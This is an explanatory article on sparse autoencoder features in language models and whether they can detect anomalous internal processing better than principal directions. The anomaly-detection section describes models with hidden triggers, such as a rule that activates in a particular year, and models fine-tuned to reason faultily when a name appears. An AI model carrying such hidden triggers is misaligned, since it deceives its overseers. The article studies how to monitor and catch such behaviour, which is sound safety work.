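# Sparse autoencoder features as a basis for explaining language model behaviour and detecting distribution shift

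## What are sparse autoencoder features, and what counts as an anomaly inside a model?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal state of a larger one as a short list of active features, drawn from a learned set that may hold millions. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs, began applying SAEs to language models in 2023, and by mid-2024 Anthropic and OpenAI had trained them on Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4. Most of that work aimed to identify which concepts a model represents at a given moment. If the features divide the model's state in the right way, they may also help detect anomalies. An odd combination of features could reveal that the model has processed an input in an unusual way, and the features' labels could help explain why. The older alternative describes the same state by its principal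 directions, the axes along which it varies most.

### Activations and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it has a vector of numbers for each token, called an activation. Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which each layer takes this vector as input and adds the result of its computation to it. The running sum is called the residual stream, and it is a convenient place to study the model because everything one layer passes to the next goes through it.

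Reading an activation one number at a time mostly fails because a single unit can respond to several unrelated things. Researchers call such units polysemantic. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) cite a unit in an image-recognition network that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In the small language model they studied at Anthropic, one unit responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Seeing that unit activate tells an observer only that one of these is present, not which one.

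The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model stores more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction and letting the directions overlap. A 1,000-dimensional space has room for only 1,000 directions at right angles to one another, but far more at nearly right angles. Elhage and colleagues proposed the idea in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) and showed that tiny networks can pack their features this way, but said they knew of no unambiguous demonstration in a real network.

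Overlap causes interference, because a readout along one direction also picks up a little of every overlapping concept that is present. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest possible case. Two concepts share a single number, h. One adds 1 to it, the other subtracts 1, and each is present independently with probability p. A decoder that reads a positive h as the first concept and a negative h as the second goes wrong only when both are present, because they then cancel and h is 0. At p = 0.01 this happens once in 10,000 inputs, and the decoder recovers about 99 per cent of the variance of each concept. A purely linear readout recovers half of it, however rare the concepts are. Sharing a direction therefore works well when concepts are rare and the decoder has some non-linearity, even one as simple as the ReLU function, which sets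 everything below zero to zero.

A polysemantic unit is weaker evidence for superposition than it seems. If a model stores two concepts along perpendicular directions, each at 45 degrees to the axes of two units, both units respond to both concepts even though the directions don't overlap. Bricken and colleagues also trained models so sparse that only one unit could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and the units were still polysemantic. They explained this with a toy calculation in which a model has one unit to predict four equally likely cases. The loss is lower when the unit covers two cases ambiguously (about 0.7) than when it covers one case unambiguously (about 0.8). They concluded that it was better to leave the model unchanged and learn the directions from its activations after training.

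### The autoencoder, step by step

Write x for an activation with d entries. The encoder multiplies x by a matrix W with n rows, where n is usually much larger than d, adds a vector of offsets b and sets every negative result to zero:

z = ReLU(Wx + b)

Each of the n entries of z gives the strength of one feature on this token, and most of them are zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of directions, using a matrix D with one column per feature:

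x̂ = Dz

(In practice there is also a constant vector to add.) The columns of D are the codebook. Training adjusts W, b and D over billions of activations so as to make the following loss small:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₙ|)

The squared error term penalizes inaccurate reconstruction. The L1 penalty adds the total feature strength, multiplied by λ. Without a penalty of this kind, training would do little to make the SAE find separate concepts, because a codebook with more directions than dimensions can rebuild the same vector in countless ways.

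For example, with d = 2 and n = 3, W and D can both use three directions of length 1 in a plane, 120 degrees apart, with no offsets. Shi and colleagues analyse this layout. If the activation x is twice the first direction, Wx is (2, −1, −1). ReLU sets the negative cross-talk terms to zero, so z is (2, 0, 0) and the decoder rebuilds x exactly. If x is the sum of the first two directions, Wx is (½, ½, −1) and z is (½, ½, 0). The right two features are active, but at half strength, and the squared error is ¼. If all three concepts are present equally, the directions cancel and x is zero. It is also zero when no concept is present, so no decoder can distinguish the two cases.

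Two measurements are common in the literature. L0 is the number of features active on a token or input, so it is 1 in the first case above and 2 in the second. Reconstruction error is the part of the activation that the active features fail to reconstruct, x − x̂. Researchers often report its average squared size divided by the average squared error of always predicting the mean activation, so a perfect SAE scores 0 and one that does no better than the mean scores 1.

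The L1 penalty is an imperfect substitute for L0 because it penalises the strength of features as well as their presence. Suppose that a single feature with a direction of length 1 should have strength a, and the autoencoder gives it strength z. Minimising (a − z)² + λz gives z = a − λ/2, so every active feature comes out too weak by the same amount. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) avoids this with a top-k encoder, which keeps the k largest features on each token, sets the rest to zero and needs no L1 penalty. L0 is then fixed in advance, so every token gets k features whether it needs them or not, and the count no longer provides information about the token. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes several later variants, including one that fixes the total number of active features across a batch of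 tokens, so that some tokens can use more than others.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs, with roughly 1, 4 and 34 million features, on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65 per cent of the variance of the activations. About 65 per cent of the features in the largest SAE were dead, meaning that they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

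The importance of what an SAE fails to reconstruct depends heavily on how it is measured. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4, then ran GPT-4 with the SAE's reconstructions in place of the original activations. Relative to the damage from setting the activations to zero, the SAE recovered 98.2 per cent of the model's performance. In terms of training compute, however, the patched GPT-4 performed only as well as a model trained with 10 per cent of GPT-4's pretraining compute. Gao and colleagues rightly prefer the second measure, because zeroing the residual stream damages a model so badly that almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison.

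### Where the labels come from

SAE features come out of training without labels. To label one, researchers run a large body of text through the model and collect the passages that activate the feature most strongly. A person or another language model then describes what those passages have in common. Templeton and colleagues found a feature whose strongest activations were nearly all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. It also activated more weakly on other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions, so the label is less reliable for weaker activations.

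Labels also tend to be too broad. Gao and colleagues cite a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" scores well on a common automatic test because it covers every case where the feature is active, even though it also covers many where the feature is inactive. They expect this problem to get worse as codebooks get larger and features more specific. It is even harder to check whether a feature is active every time its concept appears, and Templeton and colleagues report difficulty measuring this at scale.

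Even an accurate label describes only when a feature is active, not what the model does with it. Shi and colleagues grade claims about a feature on six levels. The lowest is only that the activation carries some information about a concept. The next three are that a decoder can read the concept accurately, that the direction is the correct one, and that the reconstruction can replace the activation without changing behaviour. The top two require that editing the feature changes behaviour through the claimed pathway, and that the account predicts new cases it wasn't fitted to. Labels based on top-activating texts fall well below those two levels. Bricken and colleagues take no position on whether models are in some deep sense made of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

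### Unusual inputs and unusual processes

"Anomaly" can mean several things, and a detector can easily pick up the wrong one. For a model that answers true-or-false science questions, a question in rhyming couplets is an unusual input. But the training data may well have contained a few such questions, and the model may answer this one exactly as it answers any other.

An input from outside the training distribution need not look unusual. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) describes an extreme case that arose by accident. In its science dataset, the correct answer was "true" for over 99 per cent of the easy questions and "false" for over 99 per cent of the hard ones. A single hard question looks ordinary, so the shift is visible only across many questions. A detector fitted to the easy questions can still react to that shift,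 even when the model's reasoning hasn't changed.

A mechanistic anomaly occurs when a model produces its output by a different internal process from the usual one, whether or not the input is unusual. *MAD Agenda*, a researcher's online notes on the problem, gives the example of a model with a hidden rule that changes its behaviour in a particular year. An ordinary date in the prompt can then trigger an unusual process inside the model. The notes also explain that flagging every unfamiliar input would be a poor substitute for detecting these anomalies, because much of the input a model receives in deployment differs somewhat from its training data and would trigger almost constant alarms.

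### The normal reason

Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center set out the idea in 2022, in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to report what it knows.) He imagines a diamond in a vault with cameras, and a model that predicts very well what the cameras will show. The model might predict a picture of the diamond because the diamond will still be there, or because a thief will have tampered with the cameras or left a fake. The predicted images are identical, so nobody can tell the cases apart from the output.

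His proposal begins with a set of cases in which the diamond appears on camera and is really there. On these, one looks for an explanation of why this particular model, with these weights, predicts the picture. This explanation, the normal reason, might be that the model tracks a stable arrangement of atoms that reflects light the same way from one frame to the next. When the model predicts a diamond on camera in a new case, one asks whether the same explanation still covers the prediction. If a thief swaps the diamond for a replica between two frames, it doesn't, since the picture is stable because someone deliberately kept it that way.

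In the general version, f is some property of the model's output, D is the set of normal cases and x* is a new input. The question is how much of the gap between f(x*) and the average of f on D can be explained by the reasons that apply in normal cases. The anomaly is in how f handles x*, so Christiano notes that a model might behave anomalously on an innocuous input and normally on an outlier. He also lists everyday pairs of cases that could be used to test a method. In one pair, a character in a story answers a factual question wrongly, either because the model cannot answer it or because the model is portraying a character who doesn't know the answer.

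The proposal has two weaknesses. First, ARC had no adequate definition of "explanation" and treated finding one as a central research problem. Second, an unfamiliar reason is not necessarily a bad one. If the normal cases contain no attempted robberies, the detector may flag a new defence that really does save the diamond, just as it would flag tampered cameras. Even with a perfect detector of mechanistic anomalies, someone would still have to judge which anomalies matter, and readable features would be most useful for that judgement.

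### Trusted data and the scoring of detectors

In practice, researchers replace "reason" with something they can measure. They fit a statistical description of the model's activations or features on trusted data, meaning examples where they know the model behaves normally. They then score new cases by how far each one departs from that description. Johnston and colleagues acknowledge that this assumes an abnormal process leaves statistically unusual traces inside the network. But an abnormal process may keep activations within their usual range, and a harmless change of topic may push them outside it.

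Their test bed comes from *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023). In that paper, Mallen and colleagues fine-tune a model to answer correctly when the name Alice appears in the prompt and to use a faulty rule of thumb when the name is Bob. They fit the detector on easy Alice questions only, then test whether it can tell hard Bob questions from hard Alice questions. Their detector uses Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an example is from the trusted average, adjusted for the usual spread in each direction. Both test sets are hard because otherwise the detector could succeed by detecting difficulty instead of faulty reasoning.

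A detector could also do well simply by flagging prompts that did not contain "Alice", in which case it would be detecting unusual inputs. Johnston and colleagues therefore used sixteen names of each kind, with different names in the trusted and test data. After this change, an activation-based detector did worse or no better on every dataset they compared except modular addition.

The usual measure of success is AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a random anomaly a higher score than a random normal case. If three anomalies score 9, 6 and 4, and four normal cases score 7, 3, 2 and 1, there are twelve ways to pair an anomaly with a normal case. The anomaly at 9 scores higher than all four normal cases, and the anomalies at 6 and 4 each score higher than three. The anomaly therefore scores higher in ten of the twelve pairs, for an AUROC of about 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect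 ranking gives 1.0.

AUROC needs no threshold, which makes detectors easy to compare, but it ignores how rare anomalies are. Among 10,000 inputs with ten anomalies, a detector that catches 90 per cent of anomalies and flags 5 per cent of normal inputs would raise about nine correct alarms and 500 false ones. Someone would have to investigate every alarm, so a detector is much more useful if it can also show what triggered each one.

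SAE features raise three questions. The first, about detection, is whether scores built on features separate abnormal cases from normal ones better than scores built on raw activations, given the same trusted data. The second, about mode switching, is whether a change in the mix of active features during the same task means that the model has changed how it answers or only what content it is processing. The third is about computed alternatives, which are answers, readings or plans that a model works out internally but does not output. The question is whether an active feature for such an alternative is a trace of that work or merely correlates with the topic.

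## Why might learned features separate causes better than principal directions?

A detector built on SAE features has to outperform a simpler baseline, the Mahalanobis distance of the raw activation from the mean of the trusted activations. That distance depends only on the mean and covariance of the trusted activations, so it misses some anomalies completely. SAE features can detect some of these, but only if the SAE's assumptions about how the model represents concepts are roughly correct.

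### Principal directions and Mahalanobis distance

Let μ be the mean activation on trusted data. The covariance matrix C is the average of (x − μ)(x − μ)ᵀ, a table with d rows and d columns whose entries show how each pair of numbers in the activation varies together. Along any direction u of length 1, the variance of the activations is uᵀCu. The first principal direction is the u that makes this variance as large as possible. Setting the derivative to zero, while keeping the length of u at 1, gives

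Cu = λu

So u is an eigenvector of C, and its eigenvalue λ is the variance along it. Each later principal direction has the largest variance of all directions at right angles to the earlier ones, until there are d of them. Together they form the activation eigenbasis. The coordinates of the trusted activations along any two of these directions are uncorrelated.

In this basis, the squared Mahalanobis distance is a sum with one term for each principal direction:

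D²(x) = (x − μ)ᵀC⁻¹(x − μ) = (u₁·(x − μ))²/λ₁ + … + (u_d·(x − μ))²/λ_d

If d = 2 and the variances are 100 and 1, an activation 10 units from the mean along the first direction has a squared distance of 1, while one 10 units away along the second has a squared distance of 100. Each term averages 1 over the data used to fit C, so the average squared distance on those data is always d.

The eigenbasis has at most d directions, so if a model in superposition stores more than d concepts, they can't all have their own principal direction. Principal directions are also perpendicular, so two concepts 60 degrees apart can't both be principal directions. When two eigenvalues are equal, the choice of directions is arbitrary, because any perpendicular pair in the same plane works equally well. Such ties don't affect the distance, since every choice gives the same C⁻¹, but a label attached to one of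 the tied directions would be meaningless.

A more basic limit is that means and covariances describe numbers only singly and in pairs. Suppose an activation has three entries, each either +1 or −1, and normal data contain only the four combinations with an even number of minus signs, all equally often. The mean is zero, the entries are uncorrelated, and every normal point has a squared distance of 3. The combination (−1, −1, −1) never occurs in normal data, but its squared distance is also 3. The three entries already match the three causes, so better directions would not help, and detecting the anomaly requires a score that depends on how all three entries combine.

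### Why a change of basis is not enough

Suppose that we replace every activation x with y = Ax + c, where A is any invertible matrix. The new mean is Aμ + c and the new covariance is ACAᵀ. The squared distance becomes

(x − μ)ᵀAᵀ(ACAᵀ)⁻¹A(x − μ) = (x − μ)ᵀC⁻¹(x − μ)

because the copies of A cancel. Every activation keeps exactly the same score. It makes no difference whether we rotate the axes, stretch them or tilt them until they line up with meaningful concepts.

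Extra directions alone don't help either. Without its ReLU, an SAE's encoder is a linear map from d numbers to n numbers. The n numbers still vary in at most d independent dimensions, and if the map loses no information, Mahalanobis distance within those dimensions is the same as before. Finding the true directions of d or fewer concepts also doesn't help if those directions are linearly independent and account for the whole activation. A linear map can then recover each concept's strength exactly, so the strengths give the same distance as the raw activation.

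This result holds only for scores that use the full covariance matrix. A score that ignores correlations between coordinates depends on the basis. Ignoring them is tempting with large codebooks, because the covariance matrix of 16,384 features has about 134 million distinct entries. In the eigenbasis, ignoring correlations doesn't change the score, because they are already zero. If a detector on features and a detector on raw activations use different approximations, a difference in their results may have little to do with the codebook.

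An SAE can't add information to the activation, because it computes its features from that activation. A detector given the raw activation could run the encoder itself and do anything that a detector given the features can do. The features may still help by letting a simple score work where it would otherwise fail, or work with fewer trusted examples. Any such benefit has to come from the SAE's nonlinearity, its sparsity and its having more directions than the activation has dimensions. Together, these amount to an assumption that each activation has a few causes out of many possible ones.

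The exact assumption varies with the type of SAE, as Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) showed in *Projecting Assumptions*. In a ReLU SAE, each feature is active on one side of a flat boundary in activation space. The same is true of a JumpReLU SAE, which sets a feature's strength to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold. Both types therefore suit concepts that a flat boundary can separate from the rest. A top-k SAE keeps only the k strongest features active, which suits concepts that differ in angle and all need the same number of features. When Hindupur and colleagues tested SAEs on concepts that broke these assumptions, in synthetic data and in real activations, the SAEs missed them. They conclude that no single type is best for every model.

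### Three directions in a plane

The smallest example of a possible gain reuses the three directions from the earlier encoder example, at 0, 120 and 240 degrees in a plane, with one concept for each:

v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (−½, √3/2), v₃ = (−½, −√3/2)

Each normal data point contains exactly one of the three concepts, at strength 1, and the concepts are equally common. The three concept directions sum to zero, so the mean is zero. The covariance is (v₁v₁ᵀ + v₂v₂ᵀ + v₃v₃ᵀ)/3, which equals half the identity matrix. Both eigenvalues are ½, so any direction in the plane can serve as a principal direction. The squared Mahalanobis distance is twice the squared length, which is 2 for every normal point.

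Now suppose that the first two concepts occur together, which never happens in normal data. The activation is v₁ + v₂ = (½, √3/2). Its length is still 1, so its squared distance is still 2, the same score as for normal data. Its sparse code is (1, 1, 0), with two active features where normal data always have one.

As before, the encoder zᵢ = ReLU(vᵢ·x) gives (½, ½, 0) instead, with an L0 of 2 and a squared error of ¼. Normal points have an L0 of 1 and zero error, so either measure is enough to detect the anomaly.

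Mahalanobis distance on the codes would not. The normal codes are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), with a mean of (⅓, ⅓, ⅓). These codes and the anomalous code all sum to 1, and within the plane where codes sum to 1, the variance of the normal codes is ⅓ in every direction. Each normal code has a squared distance of 2, as before, but the anomaly has a squared distance of only ½, so it appears more normal than any normal point. The SAE helps here only if the detector uses distinctive properties of a sparse code, such as the number of active features, which ones occur together, or how much they leave unexplained.

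The example also makes raw activations look less useful than they are. A nearest-neighbour detector, which scores an activation by its distance from the closest trusted example, would easily catch the anomaly, because it lies at distance 1 from the nearest normal point while each normal point coincides with others. The failure therefore comes from summarising the activations by their mean and covariance, since the raw activations contain everything needed to detect the anomaly.

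Features could still have an advantage when many concepts combine freely. With 1,000 concepts and three present at a time, there are about 166 million possible combinations, and a nearest-neighbour detector may flag a harmless one because no trusted example resembles it. A detector that checked pairs of features would have only 499,500 pairs to learn. This reduction is probably the best mathematical argument for a codebook, but it depends on the features matching the concepts.

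The cause of the activation in the example is also unclear. A single new concept at 60 degrees would produce the same activation, and so would the third concept at a strength of −1, because v₁ + v₂ = −v₃. The usual SAE rules out the latter possibility because it doesn't allow negative strengths. In *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026) argue that this forces an SAE to use two features for opposites such as "pressure too high" and "pressure too low". They trained SAEs with signed strengths on two small language models, Pythia-1B and SmolLM3-3B. Between about 4 and 77 per cent of the features were substantially active with both signs, depending on the model, the site within it and the size of the codebook. This doesn't show that the two signs had opposite meanings.

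The same anomalous activation therefore gets a different code under each of these rules:

| Rule for choosing the code | Code | Active features | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparsest exact code, no negative strengths | (1, 1, 0) | 2 | 0 |
| ReLU encoder | (½, ½, 0) | 2 | ¼ |
| JumpReLU encoder with a threshold of 0.6 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| Top-k encoder with k = 1 | (½, 0, 0) or (0, ½, 0) | 1 | ¾ |
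| Sparsest exact code, signed strengths | (0, 0, −1) | 1 | 0 |

All five rules reconstruct every normal point perfectly with one active feature, so the normal data gives no reason to prefer one over another. Under four of them, the anomaly shows up in L0 or the error. Under the remaining rule, which allows signed strengths, it shows up only as a minus sign. Only the first two rules explain the anomaly as "concepts one and two together".

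### Separating concepts in real models

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2026) tested how well features line up with concepts in real models by comparing SAE features with neurons, here meaning the individual numbers in an activation. The study used Gemma-2-2B and an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Five datasets supplied the concepts, which were parts of speech, types of named entity, news topics, emotions and the 14 categories of DBpedia, a collection of encyclopedia entries.

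Their score uses the Jensen–Shannon distance, a measure of how far apart several probability distributions are. For each unit (a neuron or a feature), they estimate the distribution of its strength on each of the k concepts, f₁ to f_k, and average these into a mixture M. With H for entropy, the score is

√[(H(M) − (H(f₁) + … + H(f_k))/k) / log₂k]

The score is 0 if the unit behaves identically on every concept and 1 if the distributions don't overlap. They then average it over all the units in the layer. For example, suppose a unit is always either high or low, and the two concepts are nouns and verbs. If the unit is high on 75 per cent of nouns and 25 per cent of verbs, it scores 0.43. If it is high on 86 per cent of nouns and 14 per cent of verbs, it scores about 0.65.

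| | Parts of speech | News topics | Emotions | DBpedia | Named entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma neurons | 0.343 | 0.366 | 0.322 | 0.405 | 0.308 |
| Gemma SAE, about 16,000 features (L0 = 116) | 0.539 | 0.650 | 0.431 | 0.621 | 0.581 |
| Gemma SAE, about 65,000 features (L0 = 93) | 0.600 | 0.709 | 0.446 | 0.680 | 0.621 |
| DeepSeek neurons | 0.367 | 0.366 | 0.291 | 0.436 | 0.325 |
| DeepSeek SAE | 0.597 | 0.698 | 0.643 | 0.718 | 0.698 |

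The SAE features score higher in every comparison, but they still mix concepts. Fereidouni and colleagues listed the 80 units with the highest average strength for each of four parts of speech. About 38 per cent of the selected Gemma neurons appeared in all four lists, compared with about 18 per cent of the selected features in the smaller SAE.

Part of the gain may come from the scoring rule, which gives a unit a perfect 1 if it is active for only one concept. A rarely active feature can earn this score by chance, because its few active cases may all fall in one class. Consistent with this, a denser SAE with an L0 of 285 scored 0.425 on parts of speech, while the sparser SAE of the same width, about 16,000 features, scored 0.539. But the same pattern would appear if sparsity really did help to separate concepts.

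The comparison also leaves out principal directions. Individual neurons are a weak baseline, since researchers turned to SAEs because neurons mix concepts. Scoring one unit at a time also can't show whether the neurons jointly separate the concepts just as well. The results support the narrower claim that a person inspecting single units will find SAE features more specific than neurons. That specificity matters for explaining an alarm, and it may be why suppressing features usually removed a concept more selectively than suppressing neurons did. But the results don't show that a detector using the whole activation would benefit from SAE features.

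### How much of this would a random codebook achieve?

A codebook with tens of thousands of directions will contain some that match almost any concept by chance. To find out how much this matters, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with some of their parameters held at or near random values. One version has a frozen decoder, so its directions never change. Another has a frozen encoder, which largely fixes which inputs activate each feature. In the third, "soft-frozen" version, each decoder direction can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

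On Gemma-2-2B, the soft-frozen SAEs came close to the fully trained ones. They explained 79 per cent of the activation variance, compared with 85 per cent for the fully trained SAEs, and automatic labels for their features scored 0.88, compared with 0.90. They matched or exceeded the fully trained SAEs on a test of whether editing features changes one fact about a city without disturbing others.

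These near-ties are less damaging than they sound, because a cosine of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by about 37 degrees, so more than a third of its squared length can be learned. The fully frozen versions did much worse on reconstruction, explaining 58 and 60 per cent of the variance. On the editing test, the frozen decoder scored 0.57 to 0.62, while the trained SAE scored 0.72 to 0.74. But at detecting a concept from a single feature, one SAE with a random decoder scored 0.70, the same as its trained counterpart. A feature that predicts a concept well is therefore poor evidence that the SAE has found a direction the model uses. The concept-separability study did not test a random codebook, so it is hard to know how much of its gain a random codebook would match.

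Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial activations whose true directions they knew. They placed 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and made about 20 active at a time. When some directions were much more common than others, as seems to be true of real models, all four types of SAE explained about 71 per cent of the variance. The top-k SAE recovered 43 per cent of the true directions and the other three only 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them among the most common. When every direction was equally common, the top-k SAE recovered 99.9 per cent and the other three almost none. So sparse coding can find the true causes under favourable conditions, but good reconstruction doesn't show that it has. For anomaly detection, missing the rare directions is the more serious problem, because an unusual process may well depend on concepts that rarely appear in ordinary text.

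A different control randomises the language model rather than the SAE. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson et al., 2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. In many settings, automatic labels fitted the random models' features about as well as the trained models' features. But in later layers the trained models' features became less tied to particular tokens, while the random models' features mostly stayed tied to one or a few. A random model has learned no way of answering questions, so its features can only reflect the text passing through it. A detector built on them might flag unusual inputs, but it would have no learned process to monitor. Well-fitting labels therefore can't show whether a detector's features reflect a learned process or only the text.

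### Concepts that need more than one direction

An SAE feature has a single direction, but some concepts seem to occupy a plane or a larger space. The months of the year and the days of the week each form a ring in the activations of the language model Mistral-7B. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) report in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* that moving an activation around one of these rings changes which month or day the model predicts.

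They prove a lower bound on how many directions an SAE needs for such a concept. Suppose that the concept varies in m dimensions, its activations have length t, and the SAE may use at most k features at once, with k smaller than m. To keep every error below a small ε, the number of directions must be at least

C(t/ε)^((m − k)/k)

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on ε. For a ring (m = 2) and one active feature, halving the permitted error doubles the bound. With a radius of 1 and a permitted error of 0.1, each direction can cover an arc of about 11.5 degrees, so a full ring needs 32 features. In six dimensions with one active feature, halving the error multiplies the bound by 32.

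Allowing more active features removes this geometric pressure, but the L1 penalty creates another. On a ring of radius 1, rebuilding the point midway between two perpendicular directions takes a strength of 0.71 on each, or 1.41 in total. A new direction pointing straight at that point needs a strength of only 1. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that adding a suitable direction of this kind lowers the average loss even when the existing directions can already rebuild every point. Their proof for the L1 penalty does not extend to top-k SAEs.

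The result is feature splitting, in which many features each cover a small part of one concept. In an SAE trained on Mistral-7B, Dalili and Mahdavi selected 77 features that respond to the names of months. The 12 main ones accounted for only 28 per cent of the set's total strength. Dalili and Mahdavi propose an SAE that switches whole groups of directions on and off, and two of its groups accounted for 67 per cent of the corresponding total. In tests on GPT-2 at equal size, their method identified the members of a family of concepts from fewer numbers, but reconstructed the activations less accurately.

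Splitting can distort an anomaly score. A small step around a ring may switch one feature off and another on, so a detector that compares lists of active features would register a large change when the activation has moved only slightly. Principal directions handle this case better, because two perpendicular axes describe the whole ring and a small step stays small. However, a detector based on principal directions can miss an anomaly at the ring's centre. If normal activations lie evenly around the ring, their mean is at the centre, so an activation there gets the lowest possible Mahalanobis distance even though no normal activation is near it.

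### Tokens that depend on one another

The SAE loss adds up a separate term for every token. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) shows that minimising squared error plus a sparsity penalty is equivalent to finding the most probable code under some prior belief about which codes are likely. Because the penalty is a sum over tokens, the prior is a product over tokens. Under this prior, the features at one position are independent of those at every other, and the expected number of active features is about the same throughout a text.

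Language violates both assumptions. Lubana and colleagues measured activations in two language models and found that the number of dimensions they occupy grows steadily over the course of a text. When they reconstructed each token's activation from those of earlier tokens, a context of 500 tokens explained up to 80 per cent of the variance. An artificial signal without this drift over time showed much less structure.

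A detector fitted on short prompts could therefore raise false alarms on long ones. As activations become denser, an SAE with a fixed L0 leaves more unexplained, so reconstruction error may rise even when nothing is wrong with the model. Comparing each token with trusted tokens at a similar position is a sensible precaution. Lubana and colleagues split each activation into a part that the context predicts and a new part, and require only the new part to be sparse. This could help detection, because a surprising change is easier to find once the predictable part is removed.

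This objection applies to principal directions too. A covariance matrix that pools tokens from every position ignores their order just as completely, and the Mahalanobis distance computed from it could also drift with text length.

### Different codebooks from the same data

A given set of activations always has the same eigenbasis, apart from ties between eigenvalues and the choice of sign. SAE training starts from random values, so two runs on the same data can end with different codebooks. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 top-k SAEs with 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2, changing only the random seed. They counted a feature as reappearing in another run if its cosine similarity with some feature there was at least 0.7, an angle of at most about 46 degrees. Unrelated directions in GPT-2's activation space are almost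 always close to 90 degrees apart, so chance matches are unlikely.

On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other runs. Many features returned in nearly every run, and a smaller group in almost none. This is hard to reconcile with Korznikov and colleagues' suggestion that SAE training may leave directions close to their random starting points. Suppose that two runs start from unrelated directions and move towards the same concept, each keeping a cosine of 0.8 with its start. Each final direction has a component of only about 0.6 along the shared concept, so the cosine between them is about 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, well short of a match. The two papers used different models and mostly different types of SAE, so each may be right about the SAEs it studied.

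The unstable features look unimportant by most measures. They were active on 0.18 per cent of tokens on average, compared with 0.44 per cent for the stable ones. Substrings were mentioned in 39 per cent of their labels, compared with 11 per cent for the stable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues also removed features from the reconstructions, four unstable ones for every stable one to allow for the difference in frequency. Removing the stable features still damaged both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions far more.

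However, these are averages over ordinary text, and anomalies are rare by definition. A feature that contributes almost nothing to the average prediction may still matter in an unusual case. Gerasimov and colleagues built a more repeatable codebook by pooling the features of several runs and keeping those that reappeared most often, and they lost almost no reconstruction quality. For detection, though, this method could discard the features that respond to rare events.

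Gerasimov and colleagues' other reply to the problem is that the span of the unstable features (the set of all points reachable by combining their directions) is more stable than the features themselves. The unstable features concentrate in fewer effective dimensions than the stable ones (about 59 to 65 per cent of those available, compared with 80 per cent). The main axes of the unstable features in one run also describe those of another run well. The runs seem to find the same region of activation space and divide it up differently. They reproduced the effect in artificial data by placing true features in a small subspace. The SAEs found the subspace but not the individual features.

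This makes it less likely that unstable features are just noise, but it loses much of the codebook's appeal. The number of active features and the combinations they form depend on the individual directions, not only on their span. Rotating the three directions in the plane by 60 degrees leaves the span unchanged, but the anomaly then activates one feature and every normal point needs two. Here sparsity would favour the original codebook. On a ring whose points are all equally common, nothing favours one rotation over another, so a label attached to a single direction may describe only how one training run happened to divide the ring.

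A detector could avoid the problem by using only the activation's position within the stable span. But that position is a linear function of the activation, and its Mahalanobis distance is the same in any basis for the span. The SAE would then help choose which part of activation space to monitor, but the score would separate causes no better than the one it was meant to replace.

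## How can a fixed set of features register something new?

Some researchers doubt that SAEs suit anomaly detection, because an SAE learns its codebook from a dataset. If the dataset contains no examples of an anomaly, nothing in training pushes the SAE to learn a feature for it. Some suggest learning the codebook without a dataset, by sampling activations at random and estimating which ones the model would process as normal. But a reliable way to estimate this would already be most of an anomaly detector.

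An SAE will lack a dedicated feature for something absent from its training data, but a detector may not need one. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, trained a small version of GPT-2, and then its SAEs, on simple stories with essentially no typos. When they put a typo in every word, the text activated nearly 30 per cent more distinct features than the clean version. The typos changed which existing features were active, even though the SAEs had no opportunity to learn a typo feature.

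### Replies to the objection

One answer is that a missing feature should raise the reconstruction error. If the model uses a direction that the codebook lacks, the active features can't rebuild that part of the activation.

Detecting new inputs by their reconstruction error may not require sparsity. An ordinary autoencoder passes the activation through a layer with fewer units than the activation has dimensions, so it also learns to reconstruct familiar activations and may fail on others. In its simplest, linear form, it keeps the part of the activation that lies along the top few principal directions, and its error is the part along the remaining directions. A detector that uses only the error ignores the sparse features, and an ordinary autoencoder may be easier to train.

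An ordinary autoencoder treats activations as normal when they lie near a surface with few dimensions, while an SAE treats them as normal when they are combinations of a few codebook directions, which may together span the whole space. Which assumption works better depends on how the model organises its activations. Some evidence supports the SAE's assumption. Delisle and Tan (2026) found in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that SAEs with 64 active features reconstructed activations on ordinary text better than 64 principal directions did.

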